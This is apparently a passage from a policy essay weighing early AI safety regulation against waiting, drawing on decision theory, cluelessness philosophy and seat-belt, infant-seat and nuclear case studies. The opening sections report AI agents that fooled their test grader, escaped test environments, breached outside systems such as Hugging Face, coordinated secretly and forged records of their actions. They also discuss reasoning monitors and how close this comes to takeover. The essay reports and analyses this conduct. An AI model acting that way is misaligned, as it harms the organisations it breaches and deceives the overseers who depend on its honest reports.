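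OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the program that scored their tests, often because their tasks were impossible to complete honestly.

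OpenAI's failure to stop the agents matters more than how skilled the attack was when estimating what a rule could add. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also was not running its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

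Other companies have had this problem too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic's models also escaped their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a Meta system gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It also says that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

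These incidents raise the likely direct benefit of a good rule. They show that agents can cause real damage that nobody asked for, and that a leading developer left important safeguards switched off during risky tests. It is now harder for opponents to argue that loss of control is hypothetical, or that companies with so much to lose would guard against it without a law.

They also show companies correcting themselves. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all its models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A law requiring this would add little at OpenAI unless the company were tempted to relax the controls, which it says have caused significant cost and delay. It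 could do more at a developer that has not had such a scare.

In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, estimates that the attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that in another six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. There is no established scale for measuring progress toward a takeover, and the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people.

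Her argument that this could be the last clear warning is more persuasive. The agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and the investigators found small-scale forgeries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. If later agents conceal more, waiting may not give a government better evidence, and studying first and acting later would lose much of its advantage.

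### Duties that would have applied

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The forged records make the second category look relevant. But according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

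Before the attack, SB 53 already required large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and regularly send the state a summary. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that developers must also consider whether a model could evade oversight during internal use. OpenAI therefore had to consider this danger in advance, but did not have to tell the state when its models escaped.

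The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and they might have missed the attack too, since they largely follow California's approach. The Illinois audit will check whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor would have caught the missing monitoring only if OpenAI had promised to monitor these tests. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how that deadline applies to the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

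Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state can update SB 53 as threats change. Supporters of early rules have this kind of correction in mind, but it also means the present law did nearly nothing about the first serious incident of this kind.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation. By OpenAI's own account, such a requirement might have prevented the breach if staff had acted on the alert. In September, it also proposed requiring companies to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems or confidential data their models had accessed, altered or destroyed without permission. This notice would have done little for Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16, four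 days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Notice could have been more useful in a case like the German one, if OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

A law could also give investigators powers they currently lack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove any nonpublic information from their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, researchers would be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff. At present a company can refuse all of this. A duty to cooperate would be one of the clearest ways an early rule could produce evidence that waiting would not.

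### Developers that ask for binding rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that "the greater risk now is waiting too long", and asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the request to OpenAI's fear that AI could speed up its own development, and to the agents' conduct in July. The July incident cannot fully explain the request, because OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework on June 3, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also called for binding rules in June.

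OpenAI had taken a very different position a year earlier, warning Governor Newsom in an August 2025 letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 that year. Diario TI is more cautious because the letter never named the bill, and calls the shift a change of emphasis. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had declined to endorse, and says it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

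OpenAI's request is open to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks made against Anthropic. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wants could become a "moat" against newer developers, who would need more staff and technology to comply. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025, saying that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often cannot. Kimura sees no contradiction in thinking the protections may also be necessary.

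Lehane's answer, which resembles Amodei's, is that the national rules should bind only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier. This would protect most small companies, but it would do less for a challenger about to reach the frontier, the kind of rival OpenAI has most reason to worry about.

OpenAI's account of the July failures is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company and outsiders confirmed important parts of it. The company's choice of rules deserves more suspicion, since it has already paid for much of the monitoring it wants others to adopt. But a rule that suits OpenAI could still make the world safer. The company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and their developers may have weaker safeguards. A national rule would help less if those developers trained and released their models abroad, beyond its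 reach.

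## The view that the direction of the effect cannot be known

People who expect early regulation to backfire and people who fear delay both think they know which way its long-run effects lean. Some philosophers and some people who work on AI policy doubt that anyone can know this. Their claim is stronger than saying the effects are uncertain. A rule with very uncertain effects can still lower risk on average, as the rule with a 0.5-point direct benefit did, but calculating an average requires probabilities, and they think no one can justify those.

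### Effects that cancel out in expectation

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), he argues that many acts affect which people will later exist, and those people go on to affect others, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If consequentialism is true, it is therefore almost impossible to tell whether most important acts are right. This would apply even to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust. Since we know that Hitler acted wrongly, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

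*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story that a priest told about his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau, Johann Kühberger. Kühberger said that when they were both boys, he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Much smaller acts can also change who exists. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays her, you and many strangers by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of those strangers conceive that day. A committee hearing on an AI bill would also change which children are conceived, and nobody at the hearing could predict whether one of them would grow up to run a reckless AI company.

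Greaves thinks the distant effects of an act do not fade away, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that so many effects must cancel out. Suppose a law has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Many will cancel, but their sum will typically still be about 1 point in one direction or the other. With 40,000 side effects it will be about 2 points, since the typical sum grows with the square root of their number. We can therefore never be much more than 50 percent sure that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

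The side effects still sum to zero in expectation, however many there are. For every story in which holding the hearing leads to the reckless executive, there is an equally plausible one in which canceling it does. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness" and thinks it should not trouble decision-makers. Which option is better in expectation depends only on the effects we have some reason to expect. A blog post also called *Consequentialism and cluelessness* similarly argues that ordinary judgments of expected value still hold when the unseen stakes are huge.

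This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which we give two possibilities the same probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if people apply it carelessly. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-colored cover from a shelf. The chance that the cover is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red, blue, green and seven other colors.

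Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, though nobody has yet worked out exactly what they are. Doctors and scientists need some form of it. The standard way to draw conclusions from a medical trial is to start without favoring any possible result, so a person who always refused to reason like this would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. The two stories about the hearing are exact mirror images, so they are about as safe a case for the principle as there could be. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and harder cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

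### Reasons that pull in opposite directions

The calculation changes if the side effects tend in one direction. Suppose each of the law's 10,000 side effects has a 51 percent chance of raising risk and a 49 percent chance of lowering it. The expected sum is then a rise of 2 points, which would far outweigh most direct benefits. A tendency too small to notice in any single effect can therefore determine whether the law is harmful overall.

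Greaves describes a harder problem, complex cluelessness. It arises in a choice between two acts when we have some reason to think the first act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be much better, some reason to think the second act's will be, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Researchers have good data on how many children the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding for health care might also make governments less likely to provide it and citizens less likely to demand it. These arguments are not symmetrical, and the principle of indifference does not require us to give a claim a probability of one half just because the arguments about it are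 inconclusive.

Mogensen compares the same charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life with nets costs about $4,500. Nets look better on these figures alone, but their effect on population is uncertain because studies disagree about how far parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. Even if nets were known to increase the population, more people might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Either could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and Mogensen thinks even a minute change could matter more than everything else put together.

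Greaves lists large government policies among the cases with this structure, and early AI regulation fits it well. We have specific reasons to think that rules drive research to less careful countries, and others to think that they give governments information they would otherwise lack. A duty to report incidents could alert legislators to a danger, or persuade them that someone is already dealing with it. We have no reason to assume that these effects are equally large.

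But Greaves also points out that many ordinary decisions have the same structure. People choosing a degree, taking a job or deciding whether to have children face good arguments on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them. Most use their judgment and are not especially troubled. She concludes that either charitable donors worry too much or her three conditions do not fully explain their worry. The same applies to AI policy, because if conflicting reasons alone made a choice hopeless, governments could not rationally set taxes or go to war.

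### A range of defensible probabilities

Someone could accept all this and still argue that each person can settle on a best guess about the probabilities and choose whatever is best in expectation, even if reasonable people disagree. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be the right answer. Mogensen calls it the "Naïve Response" because he thinks our evidence about long-run effects is too thin and too mixed to justify any exact probability. He suggests representing a person's beliefs by the set of all probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence.

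In another invented example, a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 points if other countries copy it, and raises it by 2.5 points if they race to overtake the country that adopted it. If *p* is the probability of a race, the expected change in risk is

−2.5 × (1 − *p*) + 2.5 × *p* = 5*p* − 2.5 points.

The evidence is so mixed that any *p* from 10 to 80 percent is defensible. The rule is expected to lower risk by 2 points if *p* is 10 percent, but to raise it by 1.5 points if *p* is 80 percent.

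We need a new decision rule to choose under these conditions, and Mogensen thinks one called maximality is too plausible to dismiss. Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative has a better expected result on every defensible probability. Here it rules out neither adopting nor rejecting the regulation, because adoption is better whenever *p* is below 50 percent and rejection is better whenever *p* is above 50 percent.

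This does not mean that the two options are equally good. If they were, even the smallest improvement to the rule would make it the better option. But if the drafters give the rule an extra direct benefit of 0.5 points, the expected effect runs from a 2.5-point fall to a 1-point rise, and maximality still permits both options. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes the same distinction about the far future, where we may have no reason to call most policies good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation.

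An opponent of regulation therefore cannot use this kind of cluelessness to argue for waiting, because it would mean that the evidence does not show whether the rule or waiting is better.

Other decision rules give different answers. Greaves considers one that permits an option only if it is best under every defensible set of probabilities, which would forbid both adopting and rejecting the regulation. She finds it more promising to say that there is no fact about whether either is permitted. This explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but it does not help a legislature decide. Mogensen also discusses judging each option by its worst defensible expectation, which would favor rejection because a 1.5-point rise in risk is worse than no change. He objects that this makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which rationality may allow but surely does not require.

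Maximality has faults too. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga in which someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if your probability for the claim ranges from 10 to 80 percent, maximality lets you refuse each bet in turn and end up with nothing. A legislature could make the same mistake with two safety rules. If one works well only when other countries copy it and the other only when they race, the legislature might reject each as too uncertain, although adopting both would be sure to lower risk.

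*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality gives too much weight to the most extreme probabilities in the set. Suppose nearly all the evidence put the chance of a race below 50 percent, but one far-fetched argument put it at 51. The regulation would lower risk on every estimate except that one, on which it would raise risk by only 0.05 points. That one estimate would be enough for maximality to stop recommending the regulation. Nobody can say exactly where defensible probabilities end, so whether maximality recommends the regulation could depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

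We could avoid this by taking the middle of the range, which in the example is a fall of 0.25 points. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that this helps, because the ends of the range are often so vague that nobody can say which is further from zero. In the example, the middle of the range would be a small rise in risk if the highest defensible probability of a race were 95 percent instead of 80.

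Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities do the most good, but doesn't know how to defend them without pretending to know more than we do. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, offers a less drastic account of the same discomfort. On this account, a person can have an exact probability that is fragile, meaning that a little more evidence or thought could easily change it a lot. You can still use a fragile probability to judge which option looks better now, but because it is fragile, it may be worth finding out more before you commit.

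### Doubts among people who work on AI

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, described something close to cluelessness in 2021. He wrote that whenever he looked into whether funding an AI project would benefit the long-term future, he concluded that the project was nearly as likely to do net harm as net good. He therefore spent almost all of his grant money on research and on training people.

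This is striking from someone whose job was to find good projects, but it doesn't show that the projects had no expected benefit. "Nearly as likely" still means that benefit was slightly more likely than harm, and it doesn't account for how large each would be. He was also judging individual grants, so his experience is weak evidence about any particular law.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works on AI safety, thinks the odds that such work does good are worse than 51 to 49. He expects the figure to approach "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people learn about more of the unexpected ways the work could matter. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause and is excited to work on it. His position is coherent if ε is greater than zero. A policy with a 50.5 percent chance of lowering risk by 2 percentage points and a 49.5 percent chance of raising it by the same amount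 lowers risk by 0.02 points in expectation. That gain would be worthwhile if the catastrophe could kill billions of people.

Karnofsky describes a situation in which the evidence about long-run effects is weak and noisy, but anyone who learns something from it does slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni thinks we cannot count on the extra half a percent, because nobody can tell which way the evidence points.

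Elias Schmied quoted Karnofsky's remark in June 2026 at the start of a list of ways that AI safety work could do harm, several of which concern regulation. He writes that a bad law can easily make things worse, and that many policies could raise the risk of war between great powers. Concentrating control over AI makes authoritarian rule more likely, and spreading it makes misuse more likely. Activists may turn people against their own cause, and weak safety work may create a false sense of security. Safety work may also speed up AI, and Schmied thinks it contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, to differing degrees.

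Other items on the list affect how good or bad the future would be but have little to do with the probability of catastrophe. Schmied suggests that some humans might use AI to seize power and do worse things with that power than AI would, and that AI systems may themselves deserve moral concern. These possibilities could make someone unsure whether preventing an AI takeover is worthwhile, but they don't show that a safety rule would fail to prevent one. Someone can be clueless about the value of the far future and still have a justified opinion about whether an audit makes a disaster in the next twenty years less likely.

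The list also covers only harms. To show that we are clueless about a particular rule, someone would need to compare its most likely harms with its most likely benefits and explain why neither clearly outweighs the other. Schmied calls AI governance high-variance, but high variance doesn't show whether the average effect is good or bad.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni has a more general argument, based on what he calls unawareness. When people compare two policies, they imagine a few broad outcomes, such as "other countries copy the law" or "research moves abroad". Each outcome covers a huge number of more detailed futures that nobody has considered, some far better or worse than others. Anyone who cares about all the consequences has to take these futures into account somehow. He thinks this makes the comparison so vague that we usually can't say whether one policy is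 better than the other.

Gunpowder illustrates his point. Chinese alchemists discovered it while looking for a way to live forever. They could not have given a sensible probability to artillery or any other feature of modern war, however carefully they had weighed the risks of their research.

DiGiovanni applies the argument even to the kind of work Muehlhauser fell back on, training people and building up knowledge. He thinks this work could have large unintended effects on events that settle humanity's course for a very long time, and that these effects could easily outweigh the intended ones, even if the work leaves a later generation free to decide what to do. He accepts that an argument about two specific options could overcome this doubt, but thinks it would have to be very strong.

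DiGiovanni cites early warnings about AI as an example of an effort whose effects people may have misjudged. Telling the world that AI could cause human extinction must have seemed clearly good at first, but it may have inspired people to build powerful AI sooner. A critic replied that this was no surprise. By 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and a few years later people were arguing that work on AI risk had backfired in this way. In the critic's view, people knew about the danger but underestimated it. DiGiovanni answers that they knew about it only in outline and gave it too little weight because they did not see exactly how it would happen.

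Research on relocation, racing and compliance should make the next AI law safer if most policies that backfire do so through dangers people have already identified, but it will help much less if they mostly backfire through dangers nobody has imagined.

Unawareness is also a smaller problem for more modest goals. DiGiovanni is writing about people who want to improve the future for everyone who will ever live. A legislature that wants to make a catastrophe less likely over the next twenty years has fewer unimagined consequences to worry about. It still has some, and a sudden jump in AI capabilities could add more. But his argument does not show that nobody can say anything useful about whether a rule would raise or lower near-term risk.

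### Lessons from experience

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks people can act well without being able to model the consequences. It was sensible for people to trust their evolved disgust at certain foods long before anyone understood evolution. Ngo thinks honesty and other cooperative instincts deserve similar trust, because they help people avoid pointless conflict. He agrees that some of the AI safety movement's actions have backfired. But he compares the movement to an adolescent quickly gaining experience, and thinks the lessons it learns may well matter more than the damage it has done so far.

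DiGiovanni answers that we can trust instincts when feedback has corrected them. We have good reason to trust disgust about food, because people whose disgust didn't stop them from eating poison died. Nobody has received such feedback on whether an act improved the far future, and AI may change the world so much that old habits stop working. Our cooperative instincts developed because they helped small groups, which is a very different task from improving the whole future. He also wants a reason to believe that the movement's lessons will outweigh its damage, beyond the claim that they "may well" do so.

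Ngo points out that people have often had to make important choices in unfamiliar circumstances, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. DiGiovanni is not sure that those people knew what they were doing either, at least if they cared about the distant results. When Ngo asks whether a theory of politics as good as twentieth-century economics would help, DiGiovanni says no, because founding a movement to improve the far future is too unlike anything that people developing such a theory would have studied.

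Ngo has the better argument about laws like SB 53, because governments do get some feedback on safety rules. Within a few years, they can find out whether developers have left the state, whether incident reports arrive in time and whether companies have made their published promises vaguer. They can use these results to decide what to do next, if they can still change course. These results would not show whether the law made the next thousand years go better, so DiGiovanni has the better argument about the far future.

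Ngo's advice about cooperation is less helpful in choosing a rule. Honesty may require a regulator not to exaggerate the danger and a company not to hide an accident, but it doesn't determine where to set a compute threshold.

### Decision rules for cautious people

If we can't agree on probabilities, we can prepare for the worst using well-known decision rules that don't require them, but what these rules recommend depends heavily on which possibilities we consider.

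Suppose a government thinks the world is in one of two states. In state A, a proposed rule catches dangerous faults and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. In state B, the rule drives developers to less careful countries and raises the risk from 10 to 13 percent. These numbers are invented as well. If *q* is the probability of state B, the expected risk with the rule is

8 × (1 − *q*) + 13 × *q* = 8 + 5*q* percent.

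Without the rule it is 10 percent, so expected value favors adopting the rule if *q* is below 0.4.

Maximin is the principle of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is a risk of 13 percent with the rule and 10 percent without it, so someone following maximin would reject the rule.

Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, where regret is how much higher the risk is than it would have been under the best choice for the actual state of the world. If the government rejects the rule and the world is in state A, the regret is 2 points. If it adopts the rule and the world is in state B, the regret is 3 points. The government therefore rejects the rule under this criterion too.

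Now suppose an adviser mentions a third possibility, state C, in which AI is much more dangerous than anyone thought. In this state, the risk is 20 percent without the rule and 15 percent with it.

| State | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Regret if the government rejects the rule | Regret if it adopts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0 |
| B | 10% | 13% | 0 | 3 points |
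| C | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 0 |

Both cautious decision rules now favor adoption instead. Maximin does so because the worst case is 15 percent with the rule and 20 percent without it. Minimax regret does so because the largest regret is 3 points with the rule and 5 points without it.

Neither of them depends on how likely state C is, so including it would change their recommendations even if its probability were one in a million. The expected-value recommendation changes little if state C is unlikely. With a 5 percent chance of state C, the government should adopt the rule if the probability of state B is below 0.43, compared with 0.4 without state C.

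The two cautious decision rules, maximin and minimax regret, can give different results. If the safety rule cut the risk in state C only from 20 to 19 percent, maximin would still favor adoption, because a worst case of 19 percent is better than one of 20. Minimax regret would again reject the safety rule, because the largest regret would be 3 points with it and 2 points without it.

A fourth state could reverse the original answer again. Suppose the full version of the rule might also start an arms race that raised risk from 10 to 25 percent. Maximin and minimax regret would then both reject the full version, however unlikely the arms race was. If DiGiovanni is right that there are always important possibilities nobody has thought of, we can never be sure the list of states is complete.

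This is a serious problem for Tokson's recommendation to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. The recommendation supports early regulation if the worst outcome we can imagine is an AI catastrophe that a rule would have made less likely, but it supports waiting if that outcome is a catastrophe the rule caused. Both are easy to imagine, so a government cannot decide whether to act or wait through caution alone. It also needs at least a rough idea of which catastrophe is more likely.

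## How AI rules differ from well-understood safeguards

Governments often have more than a rough idea of whether a safety rule helps. A transport agency, for example, can compare road deaths in places with and without a seat-belt law. Such a law becomes a well-understood safeguard once researchers have measured its effects often enough to predict them, including the unwelcome ones. No AI safety rule has reached that point, though some are much closer than others.

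### What makes a safeguard well understood

The harm has to happen often enough for a safeguard's effect to stand out from chance. By chance alone, the number of deaths in a year typically varies by about its square root. In a state with 100 road deaths a year, that means swings of about 10, which would hide the effect of a law that saves 7 people. In a country with 10,000 road deaths a year, the same 7% reduction saves 700 people, which is easy to see against swings of about 100.

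AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries most people, so there are no past cases to count. Suppose a rule either halves the annual chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 percent if the rule works and 82 percent if it doesn't. After ten such years, someone who started out 50 percent confident that the rule works should be only about 53 percent confident.

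To learn whether a safeguard works, researchers also need quick results and something to compare them with. American states adopted seat-belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and California's law covers most of the American ones, which leaves few for comparison.

Safeguards are easier to study when the technology stays the same. Seat belts work much the same way in new cars as in old ones, so a study from twenty years ago is still useful. Frontier models change so quickly that a study of one may be out of date before it is published.

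Someone must also be able to estimate the side effects. This is often the hardest part, because it means predicting how people will avoid a rule and how dangerous their alternative will be.

These differences are matters of degree, and even familiar safeguards can fall short. Laws require young children to ride in safety seats, and crashes are common enough to study in detail. Yet *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Child Safety Seats and Seat Belts*, which analyzes three large samples of crashes, finds no apparent difference between child seats and lap-and-shoulder belts in preventing the two most serious categories of injury among children aged two to six. The seats did reduce the least serious injuries by 25 percent.

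### Seat belts and risk compensation

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had no effect on the highway death rate.

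This response is called risk compensation. If a belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, she would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit, which seems unlikely. But pedestrians and cyclists have no belts, so any extra crashes only add to their danger. Peltzman believed that extra deaths outside cars had canceled out the lives saved inside them, according to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

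Peltzman related published trends in deaths to economic conditions and other factors. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, instead used details of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died in those four years without the federal standards. Cars that had to meet the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas risk compensation predicts more. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data. He also found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of compensation.

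These studies tested the federal standards as a package. Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test, because states introduced them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) combined those dates with data on belt use in every US jurisdiction. They found that belts save lives, though significantly fewer than the federal road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant support for risk compensation.

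*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data from 1997 to 2019. "Primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 percent. In one set of estimates, deaths fell by about 5 percent in the year a law took effect and by nearly 9 percent after four years or more. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine drivers for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else, had a weaker effect that disappeared under some methods.

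The main estimates showed no increase in deaths among people outside vehicles, but a few alternative calculations did. For example, when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to more populous states, three of four estimates suggested that these deaths rose after a state upgraded from a secondary to a primary law.

The evidence is therefore strong that primary belt laws save lives on balance, and fairly strong that risk compensation is small. Peltzman's mechanism was plausible, and people who argue that AI regulation will backfire often rely on mechanisms that are only plausible. It took decades of research to show that his was mostly too weak to matter, even though traffic deaths happen every day.

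### Child seats on aircraft

A safeguard can work as intended and still cause deaths. In the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to require a safety seat for every child under two on a commercial flight. Parents would no longer be able to hold these children on their laps and might have to buy them tickets, so some families would drive instead. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) calculated how many families would have to switch to driving for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented.

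The benefit was small because air travel was already very safe. Children under two boarded planes about 6.5 million times a year, and US airlines had averaged 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings. That comes to 1.8 deaths a year if small children face the same risk as everyone else. Only 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes with survivors, where a seat might help, so seats might prevent at most 0.54 deaths a year.

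Newman and colleagues assumed that a child in a safety seat has half the average passenger's risk in such a crash, and that a child without one has 2.5 times the risk of a child with one. Under these assumptions, the expected deaths are 0.27 a year with seats and 0.68 without them, so the seats would save about one child every two and a half years.

American roads had 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. The researchers multiplied this rate by 0.3, because parents of young children tend to drive soberly and would mostly use safer roads for these trips, and by 1.5, because a family car carries more people than average. If every family drove, with 300 miles of driving for each boarding avoided, about 13.2 people would die on the road each year. Families of three would also avoid the risk of flying, which would prevent about 5.4 deaths, for a net increase of about 7.8.

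The share of families that turns the benefit into a loss is therefore roughly

0.4 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 5 percent.

Newman and colleagues' fuller calculation puts the threshold at 5.4 percent. Ignoring the plane-crash risk that families avoid by driving would have lowered it to about 3 percent and made the rule look worse than it was.

The threshold rises to about 13 percent if each avoided boarding adds 200 miles of driving instead of 300, and falls to about 1 percent if the families are as likely to die on the road as average drivers. In 1995, the FAA estimated that about 20 percent of families would drive, which would make the rule harmful under any of these assumptions. But the National Transportation Safety Board thought this estimate was too high, and Newman and colleagues did not estimate the share themselves.

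The case against the airline infant seat rule did not depend on families switching to driving. Even if no family switched, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented, at $200 a ticket. Newman said in UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) that the same money could save many more lives if the country spent it on other safety measures.

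This calculation is a good example of how to argue that a rule will backfire. The researchers identified the response that would do the damage, worked out how large it would have to be for the rule to backfire, and compared that with an independent estimate. They could do this because they knew how dangerous both flying and driving were before the rule existed.

### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

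Closing nuclear plants to prevent accidents exposes people to the risks of the power sources that replace them. Germany decided to speed up its nuclear phase-out after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly electricity market records to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

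The phase-out cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of this, and gas plants and imports replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from these deaths.

Another estimate, based on pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At the study's value of $7.9 million per life, the lower figure implies about 540 deaths a year. The method counts only people within 20 kilometers of a plant, so it probably misses some of the harm. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), the published version of the study, gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

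Estimates of deaths from the extra pollution differ by a factor of about two, but all are in the hundreds per year. The benefit, a lower risk from accidents and waste storage, is harder to measure, as *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) concedes. The paper compares the cost with the largest available estimates of that benefit and finds the benefit far smaller. This conclusion is probably right, but it depends on estimates of how often reactors fail disastrously, and there have been few disasters to learn from. AI rules are even harder to assess, because good data are lacking on both the danger they target and their side effects.

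Japan also lost most of its nuclear electricity after Fukushima, and its electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. Their summary of this work, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compares these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their results hold for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did.

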